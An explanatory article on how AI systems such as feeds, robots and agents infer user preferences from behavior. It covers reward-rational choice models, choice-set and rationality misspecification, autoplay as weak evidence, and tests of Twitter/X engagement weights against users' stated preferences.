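# Deciding which user behaviors an AI may treat as evidence of preferences

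## What a preference signal is and why behavior is ambiguous

AI systems that choose things for people, such as video feeds, chatbots and software agents that carry out tasks, need evidence of what those people want, and much of it comes from what users do. A *preference signal* is any user behavior that a system treats as evidence of what the user wants, such as clicking, rating, replying or spending time on a page. Designers have to decide which behaviors count, which is hard because people do the same thing for different reasons.

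In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, the recommender researcher Christoph Trattner (2026) describes a person whose friend is having tests for a serious illness. For two weeks the person reads everything about it, watches explainer videos and opens headlines about new treatments. The results are reassuring, and both of them move on. The feed may keep showing content about the illness, because for two weeks the person behaved like someone who wanted to know about it. That inference was correct at the time, but it became wrong when the system treated a temporary worry as a lasting interest.

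All of this reading was *incidental behavior*, meaning acts that someone does for another purpose but that a system uses as evidence. *Explicit feedback* is an act meant to tell the system something, such as a rating, a setting or an instruction to stop showing a topic. The distinction is sometimes unclear. For example, a like under a friend's post is usually meant for the friend, but the platform counts it anyway.

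A person's "preference" can also mean different things. The textbook chapter *Preferences* separates stated preferences, which people express, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices, and from idealized preferences, which people would hold with perfect information and judgment. No working system can supply perfect judgment, so a milder notion is more useful here. A *reflective preference* is what a person would endorse wanting after thinking about it. In the illness case, the revealed preference was for more about the disease. If anyone had asked in the third week, the stated preference would have been for none. The reflective preference may have differed from both even during the scare, for example by favoring one reliable medical source and no headlines about miracle cures.

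Researchers can measure revealed and stated preferences in the same person. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) gave young adults one minute with a mock feed of eight posts, told them to engage instinctively, and counted their engagements as revealed preference. To measure stated preference, it gave them ten coins to divide among eight other posts from the same categories. The time limit and the instruction favor quick reactions, which is realistic for a feed, but the measure of revealed preference therefore includes habit as well as deliberate choice.

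Second-order preferences, which are preferences about which inclinations to have, are harder to infer from behavior. *Recommended Selves* (2026) holds that behavioral data cannot disclose them. Its example, from Schuster and Lazar, is someone who falls for clickbait about 1990s celebrities but would rather not be the sort of person who does. The click looks the same whether or not the person regrets the habit. The claim seems right about clicks but too strong about behavior in general, since installing a site blocker reveals quite a lot about a person's second-order preferences.

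### From a log to a recommendation

A platform turns behavior into a decision in roughly four steps. It logs each event, recording the user, the video, the seconds watched, and the video's position in the feed. Its designers then choose a label, a rule for which events count as success. One common rule treats a completed video as a positive example and a sample of unwatched videos as negative ones. Engineers train a model to predict the label from the user's history, and the system ranks new videos by the prediction. The platform logs the user's response, and the cycle repeats. An agent that acts for someone may make a purchase or send an email in the fourth step instead of ranking videos.

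A log entry records that someone watched 90 seconds of a 90-second video, and labeling that entry "wanted it" adds an interpretation. A model trained on such labels can become extremely good at predicting completions without anyone having checked that people wanted the videos they completed. The labels rest on the assumption that behavior is a useful proxy for what users want, need or value, which *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes as effective for personalization but imperfect. The paper raises the particular concern that signals from high-volume settings over-represent fast, emotional reactions.

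The log is flawed even before anyone labels it. Watch time depends on the video's length, according to *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026), so 90 seconds can be a full viewing of a clip or an early exit from a lecture. Some watch time is only the time people take to notice that they are not interested. According to *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026), the recommender's earlier guesses also determine whether an item appears, where in the list and to whom, so its click rate reflects its exposure as well as its appeal. In the third week, the reader's feed is full of videos about the illness. The reader watches a few because they are there, which adds what looks like new evidence of interest to the log.

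Random assignment can remove this last problem. The same paper uses headline tests from the website Upworthy, which randomly assigned different headlines to the same article and image, so that a difference in clicks reflects the wording alone. Such a test shows which headline draws more clicks, but not why people clicked.

### One finished video

One video about the illness played to the end on the reader's phone. Trattner gives three possible reasons: the person enjoyed it, it frightened them, or they were checking whether it was true. A fourth is that autoplay started the video while the phone lay on the table. The watch-time record is the same in all four cases, but they call for different responses. Someone who enjoyed the video might like another. A frightened viewer may be better off with fewer videos, or calmer ones. Someone who was fact-checking has finished with the subject, and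 would want less from whoever made the video if it turned out to be false. If autoplay started the video, the record supports no conclusion about the viewer.

Other signals, such as a comment or a follow-up search, can make some of these explanations more likely than others, and Trattner acknowledges that watch time is only one of many signals. But *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that even with several kinds of feedback, it is difficult to determine a user's absolute level of satisfaction from behavior alone. It addresses this by putting a short questionnaire in the video player.

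The autoplay reading has a precise form. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a choice between two options as the sum of a preference and a push from the default:

log-odds of choosing A over B = attention × (value of A − value of B) + default push

Suppose viewers let the next video run 80 percent of the time and stop it 20 percent of the time, which gives log-odds of about 1.39. Three explanations fit these numbers. Viewers may attend fully (attention 1), value the next video 1.39 units more than stopping, and feel no push from the default. They may have no preference, with autoplay supplying the whole 1.39. Or they may prefer stopping by one unit, but with attention of only 0.2, that preference subtracts just 0.2 from a default push of 1.59. The paper proves that whatever values one assumes, some set of default effects reproduces the observed choices exactly. More data of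 the same kind does not help, because every new observation fits all the explanations equally well. Changing the conditions might help. A viewer who starts the next video by hand when the default is to stop gives much better evidence of wanting it.

### Preferences and errors

A more basic difficulty than defaults is that a person may make mistakes of an unknown kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could still recover such a person's preferences from behavior. They model the person as a reward function and a "planner". The reward function represents what the person wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns those wants into actions, and includes all of the person's skill, bias and error. The observer sees only behavior, but is assumed to know exactly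 what the person would do in every situation, so that lack of data is not part of the problem.

Even then, behavior does not rule out any reward function. Every reward function is compatible with the observed behavior, because a planner could output that behavior regardless of the reward.

A lost chess game makes the point less abstractly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, observes that the loser must have made a mistake, and that a machine which assumed perfect rationality might conclude that the player preferred to lose. So there are two pairs of preference and error to choose from:

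- The player wants to win and overlooked the opponent's reply.
- The player wants to lose and made no error.

Both predict the same move. The illness reader could likewise be someone who wants to learn about the disease and picks videos accordingly, or someone who wants to stop thinking about it but keeps giving in to alarming thumbnails. A feed should treat these two people very differently.

Preferring simpler explanations does not let a system rule out players who secretly want to lose, even if such players seem far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair of planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Given any pair, one can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner pursue the reverse of whatever reward it receives. The behavior is unchanged and the program is barely longer, so simplicity cannot distinguish a set of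 preferences from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which biases act when and how strongly. This second argument is a conjecture with informal support, and the formal results depend on choosing a "reasonable" programming language.

Whatever the system does, its regret will be at least half the maximum possible under some reward function compatible with the behavior, where regret is the value lost compared with the best course of action. This is a worst case over every logically possible combination of wants and errors, most of which nobody needs to take seriously. People routinely judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this agreement to shared "normative assumptions" about which preferences are likely and what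 counts as roughly rational, which they say observation alone cannot supply.

The designer of a deployed system therefore has to supply the assumptions. One such normative assumption is that a completed video is a positive example. This may be a decent assumption for comedy clips and a poor one for videos about cancer, but the designer cannot determine that from the log.

Experiments help once some assumptions are in place. Economists and machine-learning researchers had already found that even a fully rational person's behavior can be consistent with several different rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that watching people in deliberately altered environments can sometimes resolve this older ambiguity. Such experiments do not in general resolve the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because an unrestricted planner can fit the new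 behavior too.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, restrict the planner by assuming that the user learns by trial and error and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, but may perceive outcomes in a distorted way. For example, a user who registers only half of the good results and chooses between options that succeed 80 and 40 percent of the time acts exactly like an undistorted user whose options succeed 40 and 20 percent of the time, so no amount of observation can tell them apart. A system can detect confirmation bias, however, by making a favored option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives the option up, while a biased one explains the failures away and persists, and a finite number of failures is enough to distinguish the two with any desired reliability. The test can't identify the user who misses half the good results, and it requires the system to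 serve someone badly on purpose. It also works only because the researchers assume so much about the user in advance.

### Two starting attitudes

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes three principles for AI. A machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences, it should begin uncertain about what they are, and "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour." He argues that people can rarely specify their objectives completely and correctly, and may be unable to put them into words. A machine that pursued a misstated objective with great competence would be dangerous, so it should keep learning from what people do.

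In *If We Succeed*, Russell takes behavior to include commands, requests, permissions and inaction. Instructions and clicks are therefore both behavior, and the principle leaves open how much weight each should get. It is not a defense of counting clicks, though it is easy to mistake for one. Russell also says that feeds built to maximize clicks learn to manipulate people into clicking more predictably.

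Researchers in this tradition find much useful evidence in acts that nobody meant as communication. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write that people "leak" information about what they want. If someone has lined up the shoes by the front door, a household robot can infer something about how the owner likes the hall without asking, using a formula that treats the arrangement as a choice among alternatives. A robot that ignored the shoes until it received written instructions about them would be less helpful.

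The other view is that a system should not treat something a person did for another purpose as a request. Trattner asks why last month's behavior should count for more than what a person deliberately asks for today. Trattner also distinguishes training a profile through behavior from correcting it on purpose, and adds that an explicit removal should last. Platforms do not fully accept this view. In October 2026 Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe their interests in their own words, but said it combines those instructions with existing signals. The experimental feed in *Compass* (2026) gives more weight to the user's words. People write down topics they want to see more of or avoid, and the system keeps adjusting the feed back toward those choices as their scrolling shifts it away.

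The distinction is reasonable because a person making a request knows it is one and can choose the words, while a reader who opens a headline at midnight has no such chance. If every pause can count as a request, people have to think about how their browsing will be interpreted. But a system that waited for requests would do little for the many people who never open a settings page, and it would still have to choose what to show them. Trattner accepts that better controls cannot replace safe defaults.

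These attitudes conflict less than they seem to, because Russell's principle is about evidence and Trattner's complaint is largely about authority. The shoes are good evidence that their owner likes a tidy hall, but they don't give a robot *authorization*, or permission to act. A robot that reorganized the bedroom wardrobe would go beyond anything the owner agreed to.

A designer therefore has to ask both whether a behavior is informative and whether the system may use it. Suppose the feed had worked out from the reader's searches that a friend was ill, and later that the friend's tests had come back clear, and had dropped the subject that evening. It would have been right, but the reader could still object that nobody had given it permission to follow a friend's medical results. Permission doesn't make an inference accurate, either. A user who has agreed to let a platform learn from watch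 time may have left the phone on the table while a video played to the end.

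## Working out what choice an action expresses

To use a finished video as evidence, a designer has to decide how much it should change the system's estimate of what the viewer wants. Jeon and colleagues give a general method, which they call *reward-rational implicit choice*. They treat any behavior as a choice from a set of options and assume that people tend to pick options that serve their preferences. The choice is often implicit, because nobody listed the options and the person may not have noticed choosing.

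The designer starts with the *choice set* C, the options the person could have taken. This set is known when someone picks one of two videos on a screen, but the designer has to guess it when someone lines up shoes. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse.

A robot's reward function scores the robot's own movements, so it can't score a person's options, such as shoving the robot or pressing a button. A *grounding function*, ψ, therefore maps each option to the robot behavior it leads to. For example, pressing the off button maps to the robot standing still from then on.

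The formula for the choice is:

P(c | r, C) ∝ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

The left side is the probability that a person with reward function r picks option c from the set C. It is proportional to the exponential of β times the reward of whatever c leads to. Dividing by the sum of the same expression over every option in C gives the probability itself, which therefore depends on what else the person could have done. The *rationality parameter*, β, controls how strongly choices follow preferences. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option.

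Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential from the modest assumption that people settle for options that fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the exponential requires the fewest further assumptions. People whose choices fall further short on average have a lower β.

The system then reasons backward with Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r, C) · P(r)

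The AI multiplies its earlier belief in each candidate reward function by the probability that someone with those preferences would have made this choice, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

### From a comparison to a row of shoes

A comparison is the simplest case. A person watches two robot movements and picks the better one, so the choice set is those two movements and needs no translation. Chatbot developers usually assume the same formula when they use people's choices between two answers to train a *reward model*, which predicts how much people will like an output.

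In a correction, someone pushes a robot's arm while it is moving. The choice set contains every push the person could have given. The robot grounds a push by smoothly bending its planned path to pass through the arm's new position while keeping the same start and end, so one push gives information about the whole movement.

Switching a robot off reveals little about a person's preferences unless it is compared with the alternative, which was to do nothing. If the person presses the button, the robot stops where it is; otherwise it finishes its task. Pressing the button therefore expresses a preference for the robot to stop. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses these two options. The formula also counts leaving the robot on as mild approval, which is reasonable only if the person was watching it.

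The shoes are a harder case because the robot never saw anyone choose. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced this kind of inference, which works by simulating the past that might have led to the present scene. In the version by Jeon and colleagues, the choice set is all the states the hall could be in, and each state is mapped to the histories that could have produced it. Few histories end with a neat row of shoes unless somebody made the effort to arrange them. Similarly, if people can reach a place by a paved path or across a carpet, and the carpet is pristine, they have probably been avoiding the carpet.

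A scene is evidence of a person's preference only if it would have looked different had the person preferred something else. Shah and colleagues describe a room that would look the same whatever its owner felt about carpets, so a robot can't learn the owner's preference about carpets from it. The inference also depends on who acted. If a cleaner lined up the shoes, the owner chose at most to leave them there.

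Explicit feedback also expresses a choice among alternatives. Someone who tells a robot not to go into the water could have told it to stand still but didn't, so a robot that stands still has misunderstood. Rewards and punishments need interpreting too, because people give them relative to what they expected. A thumbs-down can mean that a video was worse than the viewer expected, even if it was better than most.

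*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) writes out choice sets for six kinds of feedback, including ratings and corrections. Even when a set can be written down, it may be hard to compute with. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out that a demonstration is a choice among a huge and possibly infinite number of alternatives, so working systems have to sample or simplify them.

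### Putting numbers on a finished video

Suppose a user finishes a video about an illness. The system considers two possibilities, that the user wants more videos like it and that the user does not, and starts with 50 percent on each. Finishing is worth +1 to a user who wants more and −1 to one who does not. Skipping is worth 0 to both. With β = 1, the probabilities of finishing are:

- wants more: e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.73
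- does not: e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁰) = 0.37 / 1.37 = 0.27

Since the two possibilities started out equally likely, the belief that the user wants more rises to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27), or 73 percent. With β = 0.2, the two probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, and the belief rises only to 55 percent. With β = 0, both are 0.5 and the belief stays at 50 percent.

The starting belief also matters. If only one user in ten wants more of this kind of video, finishing the same video at β = 1 raises the system's belief that the user wants more from 10 to 23 percent, so the system should still conclude that the user probably doesn't.

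Now suppose that autoplay started the video while the phone lay on the table. The choice set has only one member, so the probability of finishing is 1 whatever the user wants, and the belief stays at 50 percent. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) prove in *I Know What You Meant* that, in general, a choice from a set of one does not change any belief.

Treating autoplay as a choice set with one option keeps a belief that starts at 50 percent at 50 percent, however many videos play. Lowering β also weakens the evidence and works for one video, but the evidence still accumulates over many. Each finished video multiplies the odds by e^β, so fifty of them at β = 0.2 push the belief above 99.99 percent, even if the phone was lying on the table the whole time.

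Most autoplay falls between these cases, because the viewer is in the room and could stop it. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) followed 76 American users and found that switching autoplay off significantly reduced their daily watching and session length. UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay* reports that sessions became about 18 minutes shorter. It also quotes the complaint that a five-second countdown hardly gives viewers time to consider what they came for. Some of the watch time in Netflix's logs therefore came from the default setting.

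The calculation can allow for this, and it shows that when a default keeps things playing, stopping is better evidence than continuing. Suppose that half the time the viewer never really considers stopping, and otherwise chooses with β = 1. A finish now raises the belief to only 58 percent, because many finishes would have happened anyway. A skip still lowers it to 27 percent, as it would without autoplay, because nobody skips without choosing to.

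### When the system assumes the wrong options

The autoplay error is assuming that someone had an option they did not have. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts. The shop also stocks a cheaper packet with more peanuts, but its wrapping is dull and the shopper never notices it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

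They then simulated people choosing routes across grids that contained lava, while a robot made wrong assumptions about which routes were available. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew which routes were available. Many errors were harmless, and median regret was zero for all five kinds of error tested. Average regret was also close to zero when the best route was available to the person and the robot knew it.

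Problems arose when the best route was one the robot wrongly assumed the person could take. In these cases, average regret was 0.228 if the robot's set of assumed options also included all the person's real options, but 2.059 if it left some out. A few very bad results raised the second average (the worst was 24.7). In one example, the person had only two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contained several shorter routes with less lava and none worse than the route the person took, so the robot concluded that the person wanted long routes with plenty of lava, when the person actually wanted the opposite.

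Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err toward assuming a large choice set, because it is more likely to include the bad options the person turned down. Jonnavittula and Losey recommend erring toward a small one. In their example, someone uses a joystick to steer a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee, and the person's best attempt still spills three quarters of it. A robot that assumes the person could have moved the arm in any way infers that the person wanted to spill the coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that in the worst case, a robot that overestimates people's options becomes certain of the wrong preference, while one that underestimates them learns nothing.

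Their own method compares what a person did with slightly worse versions of it, such as the same movement made with clumsier or lazier use of the joystick. Compared with these, the movement that spilled the coffee looks like an attempt to keep the cup upright. In a study with ten students and three tasks, a robot using this method worked out the intended task more accurately than one that assumed the students could have demonstrated anything.

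The proofs assume a person who never makes mistakes, and the two groups disagree about which error makes a robot overconfident. But their practical advice conflicts less than it appears to. In both groups' bad cases, the robot compares the person's choice with better options the person never had. In Freedman and colleagues' worst case, it also leaves out worse options the person avoided. A designer can guard against both errors by excluding options the person didn't have and including the worse ones they avoided, roughly as Jonnavittula and Losey's method does.

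For a feed, the choice set should therefore be what was on the screen, plus the option of leaving, and not the whole catalog. Suppose the feed offers six alarming videos about an illness and the user opens the calmest. That looks like a taste for alarming videos when compared with the whole catalog, but a taste for calmer ones when compared with the other five. The platform has a record of which six it displayed, but not of which ones the user noticed.

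### When the system assumes the wrong β

Researchers have often set β to 1 or some other convenient number and used it for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested how this affects reward learning, mostly with simulated people moving around colored grids. Setting β too high harmed learning a lot, and setting it too low harmed it much less.

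When a person chooses badly, the probability the formula gives that choice under their true preferences shrinks exponentially as β rises, so a system with a high β drops the correct explanation. With a low β, the system keeps considering it. If the person makes no mistakes, their true preferences remain among the best explanations at any β, and a low value only makes the system slower to reach a conclusion.

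A viewer who does not want more illness videos but whose real β is 0.2 will finish each one 45 percent of the time, and will finish six or more out of ten about a quarter of the time. After six finishes and four skips, a system that assumes β = 1 assigns an 88 percent probability to this viewer wanting more. A system with the right β assigns 60 percent, which is still mistaken but much easier to reverse.

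Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by giving people a known goal and watching how well they pursued it. In a study with seven people, they made the controls for demonstrating a route slippery and kept comparisons easy. Fitting β to each person's behavior improved what the system learned from demonstrations, but it made little difference for comparisons, where people were already choosing almost perfectly. A video platform can't assign its viewers a preference, so the nearest substitute is to ask them what they thought of videos they finished or skipped and see how well their behavior predicted their answers.

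Newer methods give β more than one value. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns from several kinds of feedback, simulates preferences and demonstrations with a separate β for each. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses different values even for the same person giving the same kind of demonstration, depending on whether that person was told which aspect of the task to focus on. By the same logic, a tap on "was this accurate?" should get a higher β for accuracy than an ordinary like.

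Even one person's β can change from choice to choice. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are nearly equal from those that are hard because the difference is difficult to see. If raters split evenly between a sound chatbot answer and one with a subtle error, a system with a fixed β infers that the answers are about equally good, even though the raters may have missed the error. Uneven attention can also produce the wrong ranking. In the paper's three-item example, most raters pick the better item in each pair, but they attend so much more closely to some pairs that the fitted scores put the second-best item on top. Inattention also increases the amount of data needed. The number of choices needed to tell which of two options is better grows with 1/β², so a system needs about 25 times as many choices when raters pay a fifth of the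 attention.

Lowering β is a limited remedy because β represents random error, and many errors lean in one direction. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, fitting β helped with shortsighted people, but the system often still performed much worse than one that accounted for the bias. Fitting β did not help with people who overestimated their chances of good outcomes.

### Ignoring a push that makes no sense

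A person's reason for acting may also be one that the system doesn't consider. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied a robot arm that carried a cup. The robot could learn how close to the table people wanted the arm, but not whether they wanted the cup kept upright. When someone pushed the arm to straighten the cup, the push usually changed the arm's height as well, and a robot using an ordinary learning method treated that side effect as a preference about height.

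The robot makes a new estimate of β for each push. It calculates the gentlest push that would have produced the same change in height and compares it with the actual push. If the two are similar, the person was probably adjusting the height, so β is high and the robot learns from the push. If the person used much more force than the height change needed, they were probably trying to do something else, so β is low and the robot learns little from the push.

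Twelve people tried both robots. When they corrected something the robot's model did not include, the robot that estimated β did significantly better, and participants reported fewer unwanted changes elsewhere. When they corrected the height, the two did equally well. Neither robot learned to keep the cup upright, but the one that estimated β did less harm. Bobu and colleagues suggest that when no explanation fits, a robot working alongside someone could stop and ask.

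This safeguard can fail when a wrong explanation happens to fit the behavior. In another test, people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot's model also didn't include. Some of their routes happened to stay clear of a laptop, which the model did include, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they were protecting the laptop. A recommender that describes videos by topic could make the same mistake with someone who watches videos about an illness because a friend may have it. Interest in the topic would explain the viewing very well, so the system would have no sign that the real reason is the friend. Richer models make this mistake more likely because they can fit almost any behavior. Bobu and colleagues propose collecting more varied evidence, so that a wrong explanation eventually stops fitting. In the illness example, that evidence may not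 appear until the friend recovers and the person stops watching.

### Four scales for common signals

Few platforms will estimate a choice set and a β for every button. *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025), from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, offers a rougher guide with four scales, each corresponding to part of the formula.

**Impulsive to deliberative** describes the person's state of mind. Resharing a link without opening it is impulsive, and filling in a survey is deliberative. This mainly affects β, because deliberate choices follow preferences more closely. It also affects the choice set, since someone scrolling absentmindedly considers few alternatives.

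**Effortless to onerous** describes how much work the act takes. Effort helps identify the choice set, because someone who takes trouble over an act could almost always have done nothing instead. Suppose that commenting on a topic is worth 3 to people who care about it and 0 to people who don't, with β = 1 and even starting odds. If commenting takes no effort, a comment raises the belief that the person cares to 66 percent. If the effort of commenting lowers its value by 2 for everyone, a comment raises the belief to 86 percent. Silence lowers the belief to 9 percent when commenting takes no effort but only to 23 percent when it takes that much, so a platform should not conclude much from the surveys people ignore. Effort does not guarantee accuracy, however. The people who struggled with Ghosal and colleagues' slippery controls worked harder and made more mistakes.

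The inferred-to-stated scale describes how a platform learns of a preference. A setting or a survey shows the user a list of options, so the designer knows what the user was choosing between. With a pause or a click, the designer has to work out what the options were. The Institute puts purchases at the stated end, which is debatable, since a purchase is a choice and not a statement.

**Ambiguous to clear** describes how confidently one can interpret the signal. People comment on things they hate as well as things they like, and follow accounts they disapprove of to monitor them. Such signals are often ambiguous because several choice sets fit the same act. A designer who can find out which set applies should do so. Otherwise, a low β is the cautious setting.

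Incentives can also change the choice set. The Institute mentions creators who ask followers for likes because they think the algorithm rewards likes, and retailers who enter reviewers into prize draws. A customer who writes a review to enter a draw is choosing between a chance of a prize and no chance.

The scale positions in the table below follow the Institute's examples. The choice sets and β levels are starting guesses, which a designer would need to check against what users say they want.

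| Signal | Likely choice set | Position on the scales | Starting β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished video | Let it run or stop it; only one option if nobody is watching | Ambiguous; deliberative and onerous if long | Low; with autoplay, correct the choice set first |
| Pause on a post | Stay or scroll on; perhaps no choice at all | Inferred, ambiguous | Very low |
| Click | The few items visible on the screen | Effortless, inferred, ambiguous | Low, and only about the headline or image |
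| Like | Tap or move on, often with the author in mind | Ambiguous; impulsive if the person barely watched | Low to medium |
| Reshare | Share with certain people or not | Effortless, inferred, ambiguous; impulsive if unopened | Low |
| Long comment | Write or stay silent | Deliberative, onerous, ambiguous | High for caring about the topic, low for wanting more |
| Search | Any words the person could have typed | Stated | High for current interest, low for lasting interest |
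| Purchase | This product, a rival product or nothing | Stated, but ambiguous because of impulse buys | Medium |
| Survey answer | The answers on offer | Deliberative, stated, clear; onerous if long | High |
| User control | The settings on offer | Deliberative, stated, clear | High |

The Institute seems to overrate two behaviors as evidence of preferences. It lists long watch time as deliberative and onerous, which fits sitting through a lecture but not an evening of autoplay. It also lists long-term retention (users returning over months) as a clear signal. But people may stay because their friends are on no other platform, in which case staying is weak evidence of what they think of the feed.

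Jeon and colleagues point out that when people have several ways to give feedback, their choice among them is also evidence of their preferences. For example, someone who opens a menu to block a topic could have scrolled past it instead, so the block suggests a stronger objection than the setting alone would.

Jeon and colleagues give each signal its own choice set and β, then combine the signals by multiplying their probabilities. This treats the signals as independent once the person's preferences are known. A viewer who finishes a video, likes it and shares it within ten seconds may have made only one decision, but the system counts it three times.

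## Testing engagement signals against what users say they want

Jeon and colleagues combine signals by working out what each one implies about a person's preferences. Most social media feeds skip that step. They predict how likely a user is to like, share or reply to each post, multiply each probability by a weight the platform has chosen, and rank posts by the total. Likes, shares, replies, clicks and time spent make up *engagement*, the activity a platform can measure. Researchers can check whether the total matches what people want by asking them, and several groups have tried versions of this with users of Twitter (renamed X in 2023).

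### How a feed adds up predicted actions

The score of a post for one viewer has a term for each action:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

According to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, the weights Twitter published in 2023 were 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with.

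Suppose the feed has two posts for someone who has been worrying about an illness. One is a friend's photo of a garden, which the viewer has a 20 percent chance of liking and a 0.5 percent chance of replying to. The other is a stranger's claim that a fruit diet cures the illness. The viewer has a 2 percent chance of liking that and a 5 percent chance of replying, most likely to call it dangerous nonsense. With the 2023 weights, and ignoring all other actions, the scores are:

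- garden photo: 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.005 = 0.168
- diet claim: 0.5 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.05 = 0.685

The diet claim scores about four times as high as the photo because the user might reply to it angrily. The model may have predicted every action perfectly, but it is a mistake to count any reply as a reason to show the post.

X has since replaced the prediction models but kept the weighted sum. It published new code for its "For You" feed on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* reports that the older system relied on hand-written rules and legacy models, while the new one uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. According to the description X published with the code, the model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement, and the final score is a weighted combination of these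 predictions. People at X still set the weights, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that the working values were not published until August 13, 2026.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the August code, found about sixty predictions for each post. A like still counts for 0.5, but a reply now counts for 5, copying the link for 20, and each second of viewing for 0.004. With these weights, the garden photo scores 0.125 and the diet claim 0.26, so the diet claim still scores higher, but by a smaller gap.

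These weights differ from β, which describes how closely an action follows a preference. A weight reflects how much the platform wants to encourage an action and corrects for how often the action happens, since a rare action needs a large weight to affect the total. An action can therefore have a large weight without being good evidence of what the viewer wants.

The formula does have terms for dislike. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that Twitter's 2023 version already gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback such as "not interested in this tweet". In the August 2026 code, reporting a post has a weight of −234. The weights multiply predictions about a single viewer, not counts of what other people have done, so some users were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. If the model gives this viewer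 a 0.1 percent chance of reporting the diet claim, the claim's score falls by 0.234, to 0.026, well below the photo's. This safeguard works for viewers who report things, but a viewer who argues with the stranger instead pushes the score up.

### Running the test

Meta says Facebook's goal is to show people posts they find valuable. Asking people whether they want the posts they get is therefore a fair way to judge Facebook's feed by Meta's own standard, although stated preferences also contain errors.

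Researchers take a sample of posts from a person's ranked feed and a comparison set that the ranking did not choose, usually the latest posts from the accounts the person follows. They then ask the person about each post, in random order and without saying which set it came from, and check whether the person responds more favorably to the ranked posts.

The comparison set matters because people choose much of what appears in their feeds, so a feed may be angry because its user follows angry accounts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) describe a similar dispute over YouTube in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Critics suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading viewers to extremist channels, but later studies found that viewers often got there through subscriptions and links from other sites.

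To learn which signals are misleading, researchers have to break the answers down by action. Suppose people say they want half of all the posts in the sample. If they want 80 percent of the posts they liked, a like quadruples the odds that they want a post. If they want only 45 percent of the posts they replied to, a reply slightly lowers those odds, and a feed that gives replies a positive weight has the sign wrong. Designers can also use this comparison to make the check on β recommended in the previous section.

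Researchers should repeat the comparison for different groups of users, because the average can look acceptable even when the signal is badly wrong about what a minority wants.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli and colleagues ran this kind of test on Twitter between February 11 and 27, 2023, so their results describe the platform in the period of the 2023 weights. They recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and covered the page so the person could not read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

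The algorithm chose tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement. People rated its choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest tweets from accounts they followed (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary). For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower.

The tweets the algorithm chose also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and by 0.75 among political tweets. They were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and people reported feeling worse about that side after reading them. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, on the theory that platforms keep whatever brings people back. Readers did report slightly more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Ranking tweets by the reactions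 they get seems to favor those that provoke strong feelings, whether pleasant or unpleasant.

The researchers then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by stated preference. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. Compared with those in Twitter's own ranking, the tweets in this feed expressed more happiness, less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between political groups.

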